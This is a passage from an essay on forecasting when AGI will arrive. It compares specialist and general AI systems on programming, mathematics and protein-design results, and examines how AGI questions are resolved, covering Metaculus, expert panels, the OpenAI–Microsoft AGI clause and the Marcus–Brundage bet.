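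### Where the two sides meet

A collection that includes Drexler's development service could meet this requirement. Chollet separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task, and he attributes intelligence to the system, not the program. Drexler's development service corresponds to the intelligent system, and each specialist it builds to a skill program. The port's container inspector would have almost no intelligence on Chollet's measure, but the service that made it might have a great deal.

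Chollet and Drexler therefore don't have to disagree about a collection that can build new specialists. The remaining questions are whether a particular collection can build them quickly and cheaply enough, how much human help it needs, and whether its specialists can work together on jobs that no single specialist covers.

**Speed.** In the four-game example, suppose the router can order a new specialist when it meets an unfamiliar game. The collection wins one round in ten until the specialist arrives, and nine in ten afterwards.

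| Competitor | Each familiar game | Fourth game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router with fixed specialists | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.350 |
| Router whose new specialist takes 75 rounds | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| General learner, which takes 25 rounds | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.425 |
| Router whose new specialist takes 10 rounds | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.440 |

The collection overtakes the general learner if it can build a specialist in fewer than 25 rounds. The data needed to build each specialist matters as well as the time. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million examples weren't enough to teach a network to drive by simple imitation. A development service that needed that many examples for each new job couldn't handle a job that has come up only twice.

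Suppose a specialist costs $50,000 to build and $1 per job, while a general system costs $2,000 to prepare and $5 per job. The specialist becomes cheaper overall after 12,000 jobs, so it would suit a task that comes up a million times a year but not one that comes up 200 times. This supports the prediction by Tomašev and colleagues that specialists will take over a lot of common work, but also suggests that a collection may never cover rare tasks. If automation cut the cost of building a specialist to $3,000, the break-even point would fall to 250 jobs, and many more tasks would be worth covering. For a question about "every task", the date could depend on the cost of the rarest specialists.

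**Human help.** If engineers have to design each new specialist, Chollet would credit the engineers with the intelligence. Drexler expects people to stay involved, because a developer has to find out what clients want. That kind of help doesn't seem to count against the system's generality, since a human contractor would also have to ask a port manager what counts as damage. But an engineer who notices that the model confuses rust with dents, and collects better pictures, is doing part of the system's learning for it.

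Tomašev and colleagues go further in places, describing a mature network in which people mainly assign and check the work. A critic could object that these people supply the general intelligence and the machines supply only the skills. Tomašev and colleagues admit that human participation could make the idea trivial. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it set the goals and coordinated the work itself, and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs.

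**Work that crosses specialties.** Some jobs can't be divided cleanly among specialists. In the library example, moving the children's room upstairs, as the client requests, also affects the weight on the upper floor. If the router sends the request only to the floor-plan specialist, it will get a good floor plan, but the building may be unsafe. Someone or something has to recognize that the structural specialist needs to see the request too.

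Forty specialists make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, so engineers can't prepare separately for every combination. A shared communication standard helps because each specialist then needs only one connection, but some part of the collection still has to identify which messages are worth sending. In the financial report, Agent D might find that revenue doubled in a single quarter. If the cause was a merger, Agent B should go back and look for news about it. Agent D may have no information about mergers, and Agent B doesn't have the revenue figure, so Agent A has to link the increase to a possible merger.

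This is the hardest problem for the claim that general ability can come from specialists alone. If Agent A understands every field well enough to notice such things, it may already be a general system that uses the others as tools. Defenders can reply that a good manager doesn't need to be an expert in everything, and that specialists could flag surprises and question one another without a manager. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might not need a central coordinator. People can test how much the coordinator has to know by replacing it with a simpler one and seeing which jobs start to fail.

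A question writer who wants to test for general intelligence without requiring a single system could use these four points as conditions. For example, after the developers have stopped work, a judge could choose 20 new jobs, five of which combine several specialties. The collection would have 30 days and $10,000 to learn each job, with no human help except a customer's answers to its questions. To pass, it would have to do at least 18 of the jobs as well as a trained worker. A single general system could take the same test.

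## What specialist and general systems have shown in practice

Nobody has run that test, but developers have several times given specialist and general systems the same tasks. In programming and mathematics contests, general models overtook specialist systems within about a year. In biology, general models now do some of the design work, but specialist systems are still better at other steps.

### Programming contests

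OpenAI compared its own systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Engineers built o1-ioi, a specialist version of the company's general reasoning model at the time, o1, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. They trained o1 further on hard programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The comparison also includes o3, OpenAI's next general model, which had more training but no special procedure for choosing answers.

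o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Software grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs, scored the groups, and submitted programs from the highest-scoring groups, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem. With o3, the researchers generated about 1,000 programs for each whole problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to generate.

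The ratings below come from simulated contests on Codeforces, a website where strong programmers compete.

| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it beats | Olympiad points, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% | Not reported |
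| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98% | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% | 396 |

Specialization raised o1's rating by 541 points, but only 134 came from the extra training. The rest came from rules for rejecting and choosing programs. The difficulty of choosing programs also limited o1-ioi's score at the olympiad. When OpenAI let it submit all 10,000 programs, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

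o3 gained another 510 rating points without those rules. On Codeforces' scale, a lead of that size means finishing ahead about 19 times in 20. It had learned to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' answers.

The comparison between o3 and the specialist o1-ioi doesn't show that general training beats specialized training given the same amount of computing, because o3 was a newer model that used much more of it. A specialist built from o3 might have done better still. The olympiad scores aren't fully comparable, since o1-ioi competed live and o3 attempted the same problems afterwards. But the specialist's lead lasted less than one generation of general models, so a company that wanted to keep such a lead would have had to rebuild its specialist for each new generation.

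### The mathematics olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two specialist systems, AlphaProof for most kinds of problem and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. People first translated the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

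A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six new problems, for a gold-medal score of 35 points. Both were general language models. They worked from the same problem statements as the students and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the same time limit.

The 2024 entry was a very small collection of specialist systems, and people had to translate the problems for it. The general models scored higher and didn't need that translation. However, Google had prepared Gemini by giving it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about olympiad questions. The problems also differed between the two years, so the seven-point gain is only a rough measure of progress.

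### Designing proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To design one that sticks to a target in the body, a biologist needs a suitable shape and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. Most candidates fail, so the biologist also needs a way to pick promising ones before paying a laboratory to make them. Specialist models exist for each step, such as RFdiffusion (2023) for generating shapes.

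In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented general models that design proteins using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialist models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose the candidates. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

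The original RFdiffusion paper reported a binding rate of 19%. OpenAI acknowledges the gap but points out that the rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers screen candidates and what they count as binding. The two studies also shared only some of their targets.

In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote sequences itself, redesigning the binding loops of six small antibodies. Of the 182 new versions, 128 still bound. This was probably an easier task because the original antibodies already worked.

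General models have also beaten specialists in some computer tests. In a test of building a protein around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the specialist RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 was about 93% accurate at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, compared with 50% for the specialist DiffDock-L.

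But the specialists are improving too. *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质* (张, 2026) reports that the latest version, RFdiffusion3, outperformed its predecessor in 37 of 41 tests on enzymes and generated structures about ten times as fast. A general model that outperforms the 2023 specialist may still perform worse than RFdiffusion3.

Anthropic instead used its general model to run specialist programs. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) describes how Claude directed RFdiffusion3 and many other specialist programs to produce working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of roughly 22% to 35%. Claude also had about 30,000 tokens of instructions (a token is a short piece of text) on which tools to use, when to use them and which scores to trust, so some of the expertise came from the people who wrote the instructions. In this project, a general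 system coordinated a collection of specialists, and its success rates were at least twice those of GPT-6.2's shapes, although the targets and screening differed.

### Where specialists still lead

Predicting the shape of an existing protein is much harder for a chat model. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without tools. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real shape, the models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22, while a program that generated random chains got about 0.14. ESMFold, a specialist system, scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on the three larger sets from which those proteins came.

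Liu and colleagues then tried to build the ability into a general model by connecting a fairly small language model to two specialists, one that reads protein sequences and one that generates structures. The combination could fold proteins, scoring between 0.64 and 0.90, but on average it did slightly worse than the same two kinds of specialist connected directly to each other. Training on proteins also lowered the language model's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers out of 350. This supports the argument that unrelated skills compete for a model's capacity, though a larger model might lose less accuracy.

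Researchers keep building specialist systems for proteins. In May 2026, the research organization Biohub released ESMFold2, a new protein-folding model, which OpenAI used to screen candidates in its own protein study.

Driving also remains specialist work. Waymo's 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September used a system built for driving. Speed is one obstacle for a general reasoning model, because a car going 30 miles an hour travels 220 feet if the model takes five seconds to think. In robots, a language model can choose where to go while a specialized controller moves the legs. Systems in these fields have to produce coordinates, steering or motor commands instead of text, which may be why general models have been slower to take over.

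### Rising tides and crashing waves

These contests cover only a few fields. A forecaster also needs to know whether AI improves at many kinds of work at once or masters them one at a time. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), using 6,648 tasks from the US government's database of occupations. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually on short and long tasks together.

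The researchers wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and gave each example to five language models from a pool of 41. People with experience in the job rated the results from 1 to 9, producing more than 60,000 ratings. A rating of 7 meant the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without changes. The models scored 7 or higher 60% of the time, 8 or higher (the quality of an average worker) 49.7% of the time, and 9 (better than an average worker) 27% of the time.

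Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. The fitted curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T)),

where T is the number of minutes a person would need. It gives 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. In a crashing wave, the same step might take a model from 90% to 10%.

Newer models had higher success rates by about the same amount at every task length. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a small general improvement lets AI handle much longer tasks at the same success rate. The models gained 8 to 10 points a year, enough to make up for a doubling roughly every two and a half to three months. The study's own estimate is 2.7 months. The length of tasks AI can handle can therefore double quickly while reliability improves fairly slowly, as the failure rate took more than two years to halve.

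This is good evidence that general models are broad. Nobody built any of the 41 models for a particular occupation, yet average success ranged only from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for the written side of installation and repair. But the sample favored AI because GPT-4 had first removed tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of a worker's time, which excluded purely physical work. Murray also notes in *How will AI automation hit* that the models received all the information they needed, which office workers rarely get in such a neat form.

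A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. Suppose AI can do one kind of task only if it takes under ten minutes, another only if it takes under an hour, and so on for hundreds of kinds. Each kind has a sharp cutoff, but the average success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer because the cutoffs come at different lengths. Mertens and colleagues found fairly flat curves within occupational groups too, but a group such as management still mixes many kinds of task. Progress that is gradual across the economy could still feel sudden to someone whose job consists mostly of one kind of task.

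### A common factor in test scores

Another way to look for general ability is to check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, as people tend to. Psychologists summarize this pattern in people with the general factor, which is the weighted average of test scores that best accounts for the differences between people.

Language models show a similar pattern. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found strong evidence of a general factor. A 2023 analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks, led by Ryan Burnell, found three factors: roughly reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling. The number of factors can therefore depend on the models, the tests and the method.

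If test scores share a strong common factor, a new model that does very well on ten tests will probably do well on a similar eleventh. A strong common factor also suggests that progress on different tasks is linked. If so, AI should go from mastering 90% of a list of tasks to mastering all of it sooner than the calculation for 100 independent tasks implied.

However, a common factor describes only the differences between models. If 100 models all scored zero at wiring a house, that task would have no effect on the factor. The factor could then account for every difference on the other tests even though no model could do the wiring. The folding scores are a real example of a weakness that a factor based on written tests would not reflect.

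The factor also doesn't explain why scores rise together. Rich countries tend to have better hospitals and better railroads than poor ones, even though building a railroad doesn't improve medical care. Similarly, a company with more chips, data and researchers may improve its model at everything, even if the skills are largely unrelated. A collection of specialists could show the same pattern. If ten companies each built forty specialists, the companies with the largest budgets would probably have better ones in most fields, and a common factor would appear even though none of the systems was general.

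### Humanity's First Exam

General models also make mistakes that few people would expect from such capable systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each family began with a question that at least one leading model got wrong and at least three out of four people got right.

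The exam measures consistency as well as ability. Under its strictest score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in all four attempts at each. The table shows six of the 18 models.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and rule-following | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
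| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% | 93.3% | 67.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

The results show both a common factor and uneven abilities. Across all 18 models, the mathematics and vision scores in the last two columns have a correlation of 0.87, out of a maximum of 1, so models that are more reliable at mathematics are usually more reliable at vision too. However, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen have the same mathematics score but differ by 20 points in vision.

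About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual mistakes, mostly misjudged positions or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with mathematics. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its score fell by 42 points in mathematics and only 3 in vision. More reasoning therefore won't fix every weakness, and mathematical and visual abilities may improve at different times.

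People did better in vision than in mathematics, the reverse of the models. They answered 84% of vision questions and 76% of mathematics questions correctly on the original, larger set, while the models averaged 83% and 98% on the final set. Across 19 kinds of question, the models tended to do better on the kinds that people found harder. A common factor among models therefore doesn't mean their abilities are structured like a person's.

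The exam can't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because its writers chose questions that models had failed. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the final exam's starting questions correctly, a lower share than the best models, and none of them had to give 16 right answers. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row only about 21% of the time if the mistakes were independent. They may well not be, so the comparison remains open until people take the same repeated test.

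The models also failed mostly because they were inconsistent, not because they lacked the skill entirely. Each of the 12 highest-ranked models could answer at least one variant in nearly every family. But an unreliable skill may still be useless to a customer. A warehouse that needs an exact count of its stock can't rely on a system that sometimes miscounts.

### Many services or one general system

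Two rival forecasts of how AI would develop have each come partly true. Drexler expected broad ability to come from many services, each built for a limited purpose. The other forecast was that one general agent would do everything, improve itself and leave other systems behind.

The rival forecast was right that breadth would come from general models. Companies trained models that could attempt all 6,648 tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study, rather than building a separate program for each. Today's leading models can translate a letter and write the code for an AI experiment, although Drexler saw little reason for a translation program to be able to develop AI.

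Drexler was closer to right about how companies develop and use AI. They usually release a fixed version of a model and replace it with a better one months later, much as he described in separating learning from competence. No single system is far ahead of the others. The 18 models in Humanity's First Exam come from three competing companies, and several tie for first place in its reasoning and language category. Claude's protein project also resembles his picture of services calling on other services, though a general model coordinates them.

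Companies also sell general models as specialist products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a model for life sciences research that became available to eligible organizations worldwide in September 2026. Like o1-ioi, it is a reasoning model that OpenAI adapted to one field, so it isn't evidence that specialist systems can produce broad ability without a general model.

Companies also run general models as teams, such as the roughly 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. If the agents are copies of one model, the company gets the division of labor that Drexler described but doesn't have to build a specialist for each role.

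The patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues has also had mixed results. They expected businesses to avoid the most expensive models, and companies do sell cheaper ones, but most of these are smaller general models rather than experts in one field. A customer who chooses the cheaper GPT-6 Luna over GPT-6.2 Astra gives up reliability at almost everything rather than breadth.

Rosa and Tomas agree that a collection of specialist systems will be able to do the work by 2029, but they disagree about how quickly one general system can catch up with the specialists. Rosa expects it in 2030 and can cite programming and mathematics, where general systems caught up in about a year. Tomas expects it in 2045, and can cite driving and protein folding, where they haven't caught up. They could watch how well chat models predict protein structures without tools. If the score rises from about 0.2 to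 ESMFold's level in the next year or two, Tomas should move his date earlier.

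## Deciding whether the event has happened

Suppose a developer announces in 2030 that one system can now do everything the forty specialists do. Rosa forecast that a single general system would arrive that year, so she wants the announcement to be enough to resolve the question. Tomas forecast 2045 and wants to see the system work first. The question's writer had to choose years earlier how it would be resolved, without knowing what the system would look like or who would build it.

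### Tests, demonstrations and announcements

A fixed test with a published pass mark is the easiest criterion to apply, because anyone can check whether a score meets it. But no existing test would convince most people that a system is AGI. AGI Society lists proposals going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Other proposals require a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, or a machine to hold down a human job. ARC Prize warns that even a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a system is AGI, and the score also depends heavily on the harness. The test also has to remain available until the question resolves. The weaker Metaculus question refers to the Loebner Silver Prize, from a chatbot contest that no longer runs.

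A public demonstration can cover tasks that a written test can't, such as building a model car. But whoever stages it chooses which attempt to show, and a system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Editing can also make a system look more capable than it is. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had edited its Astra demonstrations, compressing 2 minutes 54 seconds of work into 15 seconds in one clip. A question can guard against both problems by requiring an outside witness and a count of every attempt.

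Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, so their statements are some evidence, but they also profit from good news and are sometimes wrong. Huxiu recounts that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintains the problem list replied that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature, and OpenAI deleted the post. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that an internal model had solved ten open problems, it published proofs that others could verify by computer.

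No computer can check a claim that AGI has arrived, and a company's leaders may disagree about it. Three OpenAI executives gave three different answers within ten days around Astra's release. Companies can also put off defining their targets, and nobody can fairly score a forecast of an event that is defined only afterward. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they will "define what that means" at that point.

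A question writer can avoid judging whether a claim of AGI is true by asking only whether a company will make one. Metaculus had a question on whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI. The forecast for that question was 1% in October 2025, as shown on the page for Barnett's general-AI question. Such a question is easy to settle, but it is mostly about companies' publicity.

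### Three routes on Metaculus

Barnett's question resolves when someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all four criteria, when the developers make a confident and credible statement that an existing system can meet them, or when a committee decides by majority vote that one does, "whichever comes first". The committee would consist of Barnett and two AI experts whom Barnett chooses. The developers' statement has to be about these four criteria, so a general announcement that AGI has arrived, like those of September 2026, isn't enough.

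Having several routes makes it less likely that a real event goes unrecognized. If a company has a capable system but no interest in assembling a model Ferrari, the committee can still rule. But more routes also raise the risk of a false "yes". If three routes each had an independent 5% chance of producing one, at least one of them would do so about 14% of the time.

Each of the three routes can resolve the question as "yes", and the criteria have no rule for when they disagree. Suppose the developers state that their system can do everything on the list, and a month later an outside laboratory watches it break the parts of the car. On a literal reading, the question resolved when the developers made their statement. A moderator could equally well decide that the failure shows the statement was never credible. A "no" from the committee wouldn't settle the question either, because the developers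 could make another statement the next day.

Ranking the routes would prevent this. For example, a developer's statement could open a 90-day period for outside tests. A pass would confirm the statement and a failure would cancel it. The committee would rule only if the developer refused access or the tests were inconclusive.

Resolving the question by demonstration still requires judgment. The criteria require a system to pass the two-hour conversation test "reliably", yet they accept a single demonstration if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. An administrator who reads "reliably" strictly could reject a performance that another would accept.

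Copies of the criteria also differ. The one on Manifold, a betting site with its own version of the question, requires at least 75% in every exam subject as well as an average of 90%. The copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 requires only the 90% average. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in law would pass under Longterm Wiki's copy and fail under Manifold's, even though Manifold promises to follow Metaculus's criteria. Anyone who copies a question should record the date of the copy and say whether later edits apply.

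The resolution date is the day the public first gets a description of the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes later. If a developer publishes that description in March 2030 and the committee rules in November 2031, the question resolves to March 2030. A delayed ruling therefore doesn't change the date, but anyone who makes a forecast during those twenty months is predicting something that has already happened. The question can stay open until December 2199, so it needs a rule for replacing Barnett on the committee.

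### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much larger group of judges. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year this would happen, if it does. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution, because the outcome is a group's judgment.

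The method lets the institute ask about events too complicated for a checklist. Nobody has to write a test for every desk job in the economy, and the panelists can consider evidence that no one foresaw in 2026. A company would also find it harder to sway a large panel than a committee of three.

However, the answer is a forecast of a vote, which depends on more than AGI:

chance of a "yes" vote = (chance of AGI × chance that the panel recognizes it) + (chance of no AGI × chance that the panel wrongly says it exists).

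Suppose one expert gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving before 2100. If the panel has a 90% chance of recognizing AGI if it arrives and a 20% chance of saying "yes" if it doesn't, the chance of a "yes" vote is about 80%. A second expert gives AGI a 95% chance, puts the chance of recognition at 84% and rules out a false "yes". That also comes to about 80%, which was the panel's actual median, though the two experts' chances of AGI differ by ten percentage points.

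The panel's median year, 2050, is likewise a date for the vote, which could come years after the first system that meets the written definition, or before it if panelists apply a looser idea of AGI. If 49% agree one year and 51% the next, the event happens in the second year even if the systems have hardly changed.

### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

An earlier question to the same panel caused a public dispute in November 2025 because the institute had reported an expected share of the vote as a probability. The average expert expected that, at the end of 2030, 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid progress" scenario over the slow and moderate ones.

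The three forecasters below would all answer about 23%, if they gave the average share they expected.

| What the forecaster believes | Chance that over half the panel chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|
| Progress will certainly be ambiguous, and 23% of the panel will call it rapid | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid; otherwise nobody will | 23% |
| There is a 38% chance of progress that 60% of the panel will call rapid; otherwise nobody will | 38% |

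Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

Panelists may also have answered in different ways. Someone who saw a 51% chance of an unmistakable explosion in AI's abilities and a 49% chance of no progress could answer 51%, the average share, or 100%, the share in the more likely outcome. The results don't show which method each panelist used.

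One of the institute's researchers defended the question by saying that asking people to forecast others' judgments lets the institute reward accurate answers. Otherwise the institute would have nothing to score, because there would be no agreed fact to check in 2030. This is a good reason to ask about votes, but a vote share still isn't a probability, and the institute had corrected its report by December 2. The newer AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

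The dispute also showed how much a vote can depend on people's views of current AI. One critic thought that even the slow scenario described AGI or something close to it. The institute's researcher replied that other people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people disagree that much about what AI can do today, the 2030 vote may reflect the panelists' views as much as AI's abilities.

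### A definition with money at stake

OpenAI and Microsoft had strong reasons to define AGI carefully because they tied billions of dollars to the definition, whereas a forecaster who answers a badly written question usually loses only points. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology. Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose those rights once OpenAI achieved AGI.

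The original contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, but with the singular "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". If a collection of specialist systems had outperformed people at most work, Microsoft's lawyers could have argued that it met the charter's definition but not the contract's.

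The larger problem was that, until October 2025, OpenAI alone could determine that it had reached AGI, even though it had a stake in the outcome. Fortune (2025) describes reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration.

A later agreement, from 2023, added a profit threshold. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave investors. According to those documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder pointed out that this could take many years, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

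The figure has two weaknesses as a resolution criterion. First, accountants can add up past profits, but deciding whether there is "the ability to generate" them requires a judgment about the future. Second, the threshold came from what investors were owed, which is unrelated to how capable an AI is. California Insider describes a Microsoft memo from January 2023 that put the company's target return at $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. An AGI threshold based on such a target would double in about four years, even if AI and the economy stayed the same.

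OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel confirmed AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare early and Microsoft had a reason to want a strict panel. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end at the same point or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't include the panel's members, its voting rule or the evidence it would need. In a joint statement with Microsoft on February 27, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

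Two months later the companies replaced the trigger with dates. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the clause was gone. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term "AGI" no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement.

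The companies said they wanted simplicity and predictability, and they may have had other commercial reasons, so the change doesn't prove that no definition could have worked. Still, in seven years they went from a verbal definition to a profit figure, then to a panel, and finally to fixed dates. A question writer can't replace the definition with a fixed date, because forecasters are trying to predict when the event will happen.

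### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, took another approach. They made a bet about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
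2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
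8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again on that condition.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

AGI Society notes that Marcus and Brundage regard passing eight tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This is reasonable because the tasks are varied, provided one system passes all eight.

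Seven of the ten tasks are ones that an ordinary person or a competent professional might do, and the other three are prize-level achievements. The pass mark of eight is therefore harder to reach than it looks, because AI needs at least one of those three. A system that did only the first seven, even perfectly, would be very broad but would still fall short, because the last three tasks test how good it is more than how general it is.

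Those three are also the hardest to judge. The AI doesn't have to win a prize, so someone has to decide whether a book is good enough for one. Suppose a system does the seven ordinary tasks and none of the others, but the judges have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing it on each of the three. They would pass it on at least one, and so decide the bet wrongly, about 49% of the time. A separate panel for each prize-level task, made up of people who have judged such prizes, would reduce that risk. None of the ten tasks needs a robot, so the result won't help Rosa and Tomas with nursing or wiring.

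### Trying out draft criteria

Before publishing, a question writer can find many of these faults by testing the draft on three kinds of case. A draft might read, "By the end of 2029, an AI will have kept a small firm's books for a year without help, and an accountant will have found no serious errors."

1. **Try it on present systems.** Ordinary accounting software can already sort a year of bank payments for a firm that has only a few regular ones, so this draft may have come true before anyone makes a forecast. The writer could require a firm with employees, sales tax and at least 200 transactions a month.

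2. **Look for a cheap trick that meets the letter.** A company could run a poor system at 500 firms and publicize the one with clean books. If each firm had a 1% chance of clean books by luck, the company would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. An outsider should therefore choose the firms in advance and count all of them. Metaculus's question may have a similar gap. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small betting market, put the chance at 76% that the system that resolves the question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI.

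3. **Imagine a system that meets the spirit but fails the letter.** An excellent AI bookkeeper might ask the owner what a receipt was for, which breaks the rule against help. Its developer might also update it in July, so that no single version works for a full year. The writer should allow any question that a human bookkeeper would ask, and any update that goes to all customers.

Each repair can create a new gap, so the writer should run the revised draft through all three again. For example, engineers could use an update sent to all customers to fix one tested firm's accounts, unless the rules forbid changes aimed at the trial. Having two people rule separately on the same invented cases also helps, because if they disagree, the wording is still too loose.

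After a few rounds, the criteria might read as follows. An accounting association chooses 20 firms that meet the size requirement, and one AI system on public sale keeps their books for twelve months. The system may ask the owners questions, but nobody may correct its work or alter it for the trial. To pass, it must finish at least 18 sets of books without an error that changes the firm's reported annual profit by more than 2%. If nobody has run such a trial by the deadline, three accountants named in the question decide from other published evidence whether a system could have passed, and the answer is "no" unless at least two are convinced.

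## Applying the definitions to the systems of late 2026

The people who announced AGI in September 2026 didn't use criteria like these. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). That Sunday, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". A week after the release, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold, so nobody could check their statements.

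### What Brockman and Huang said

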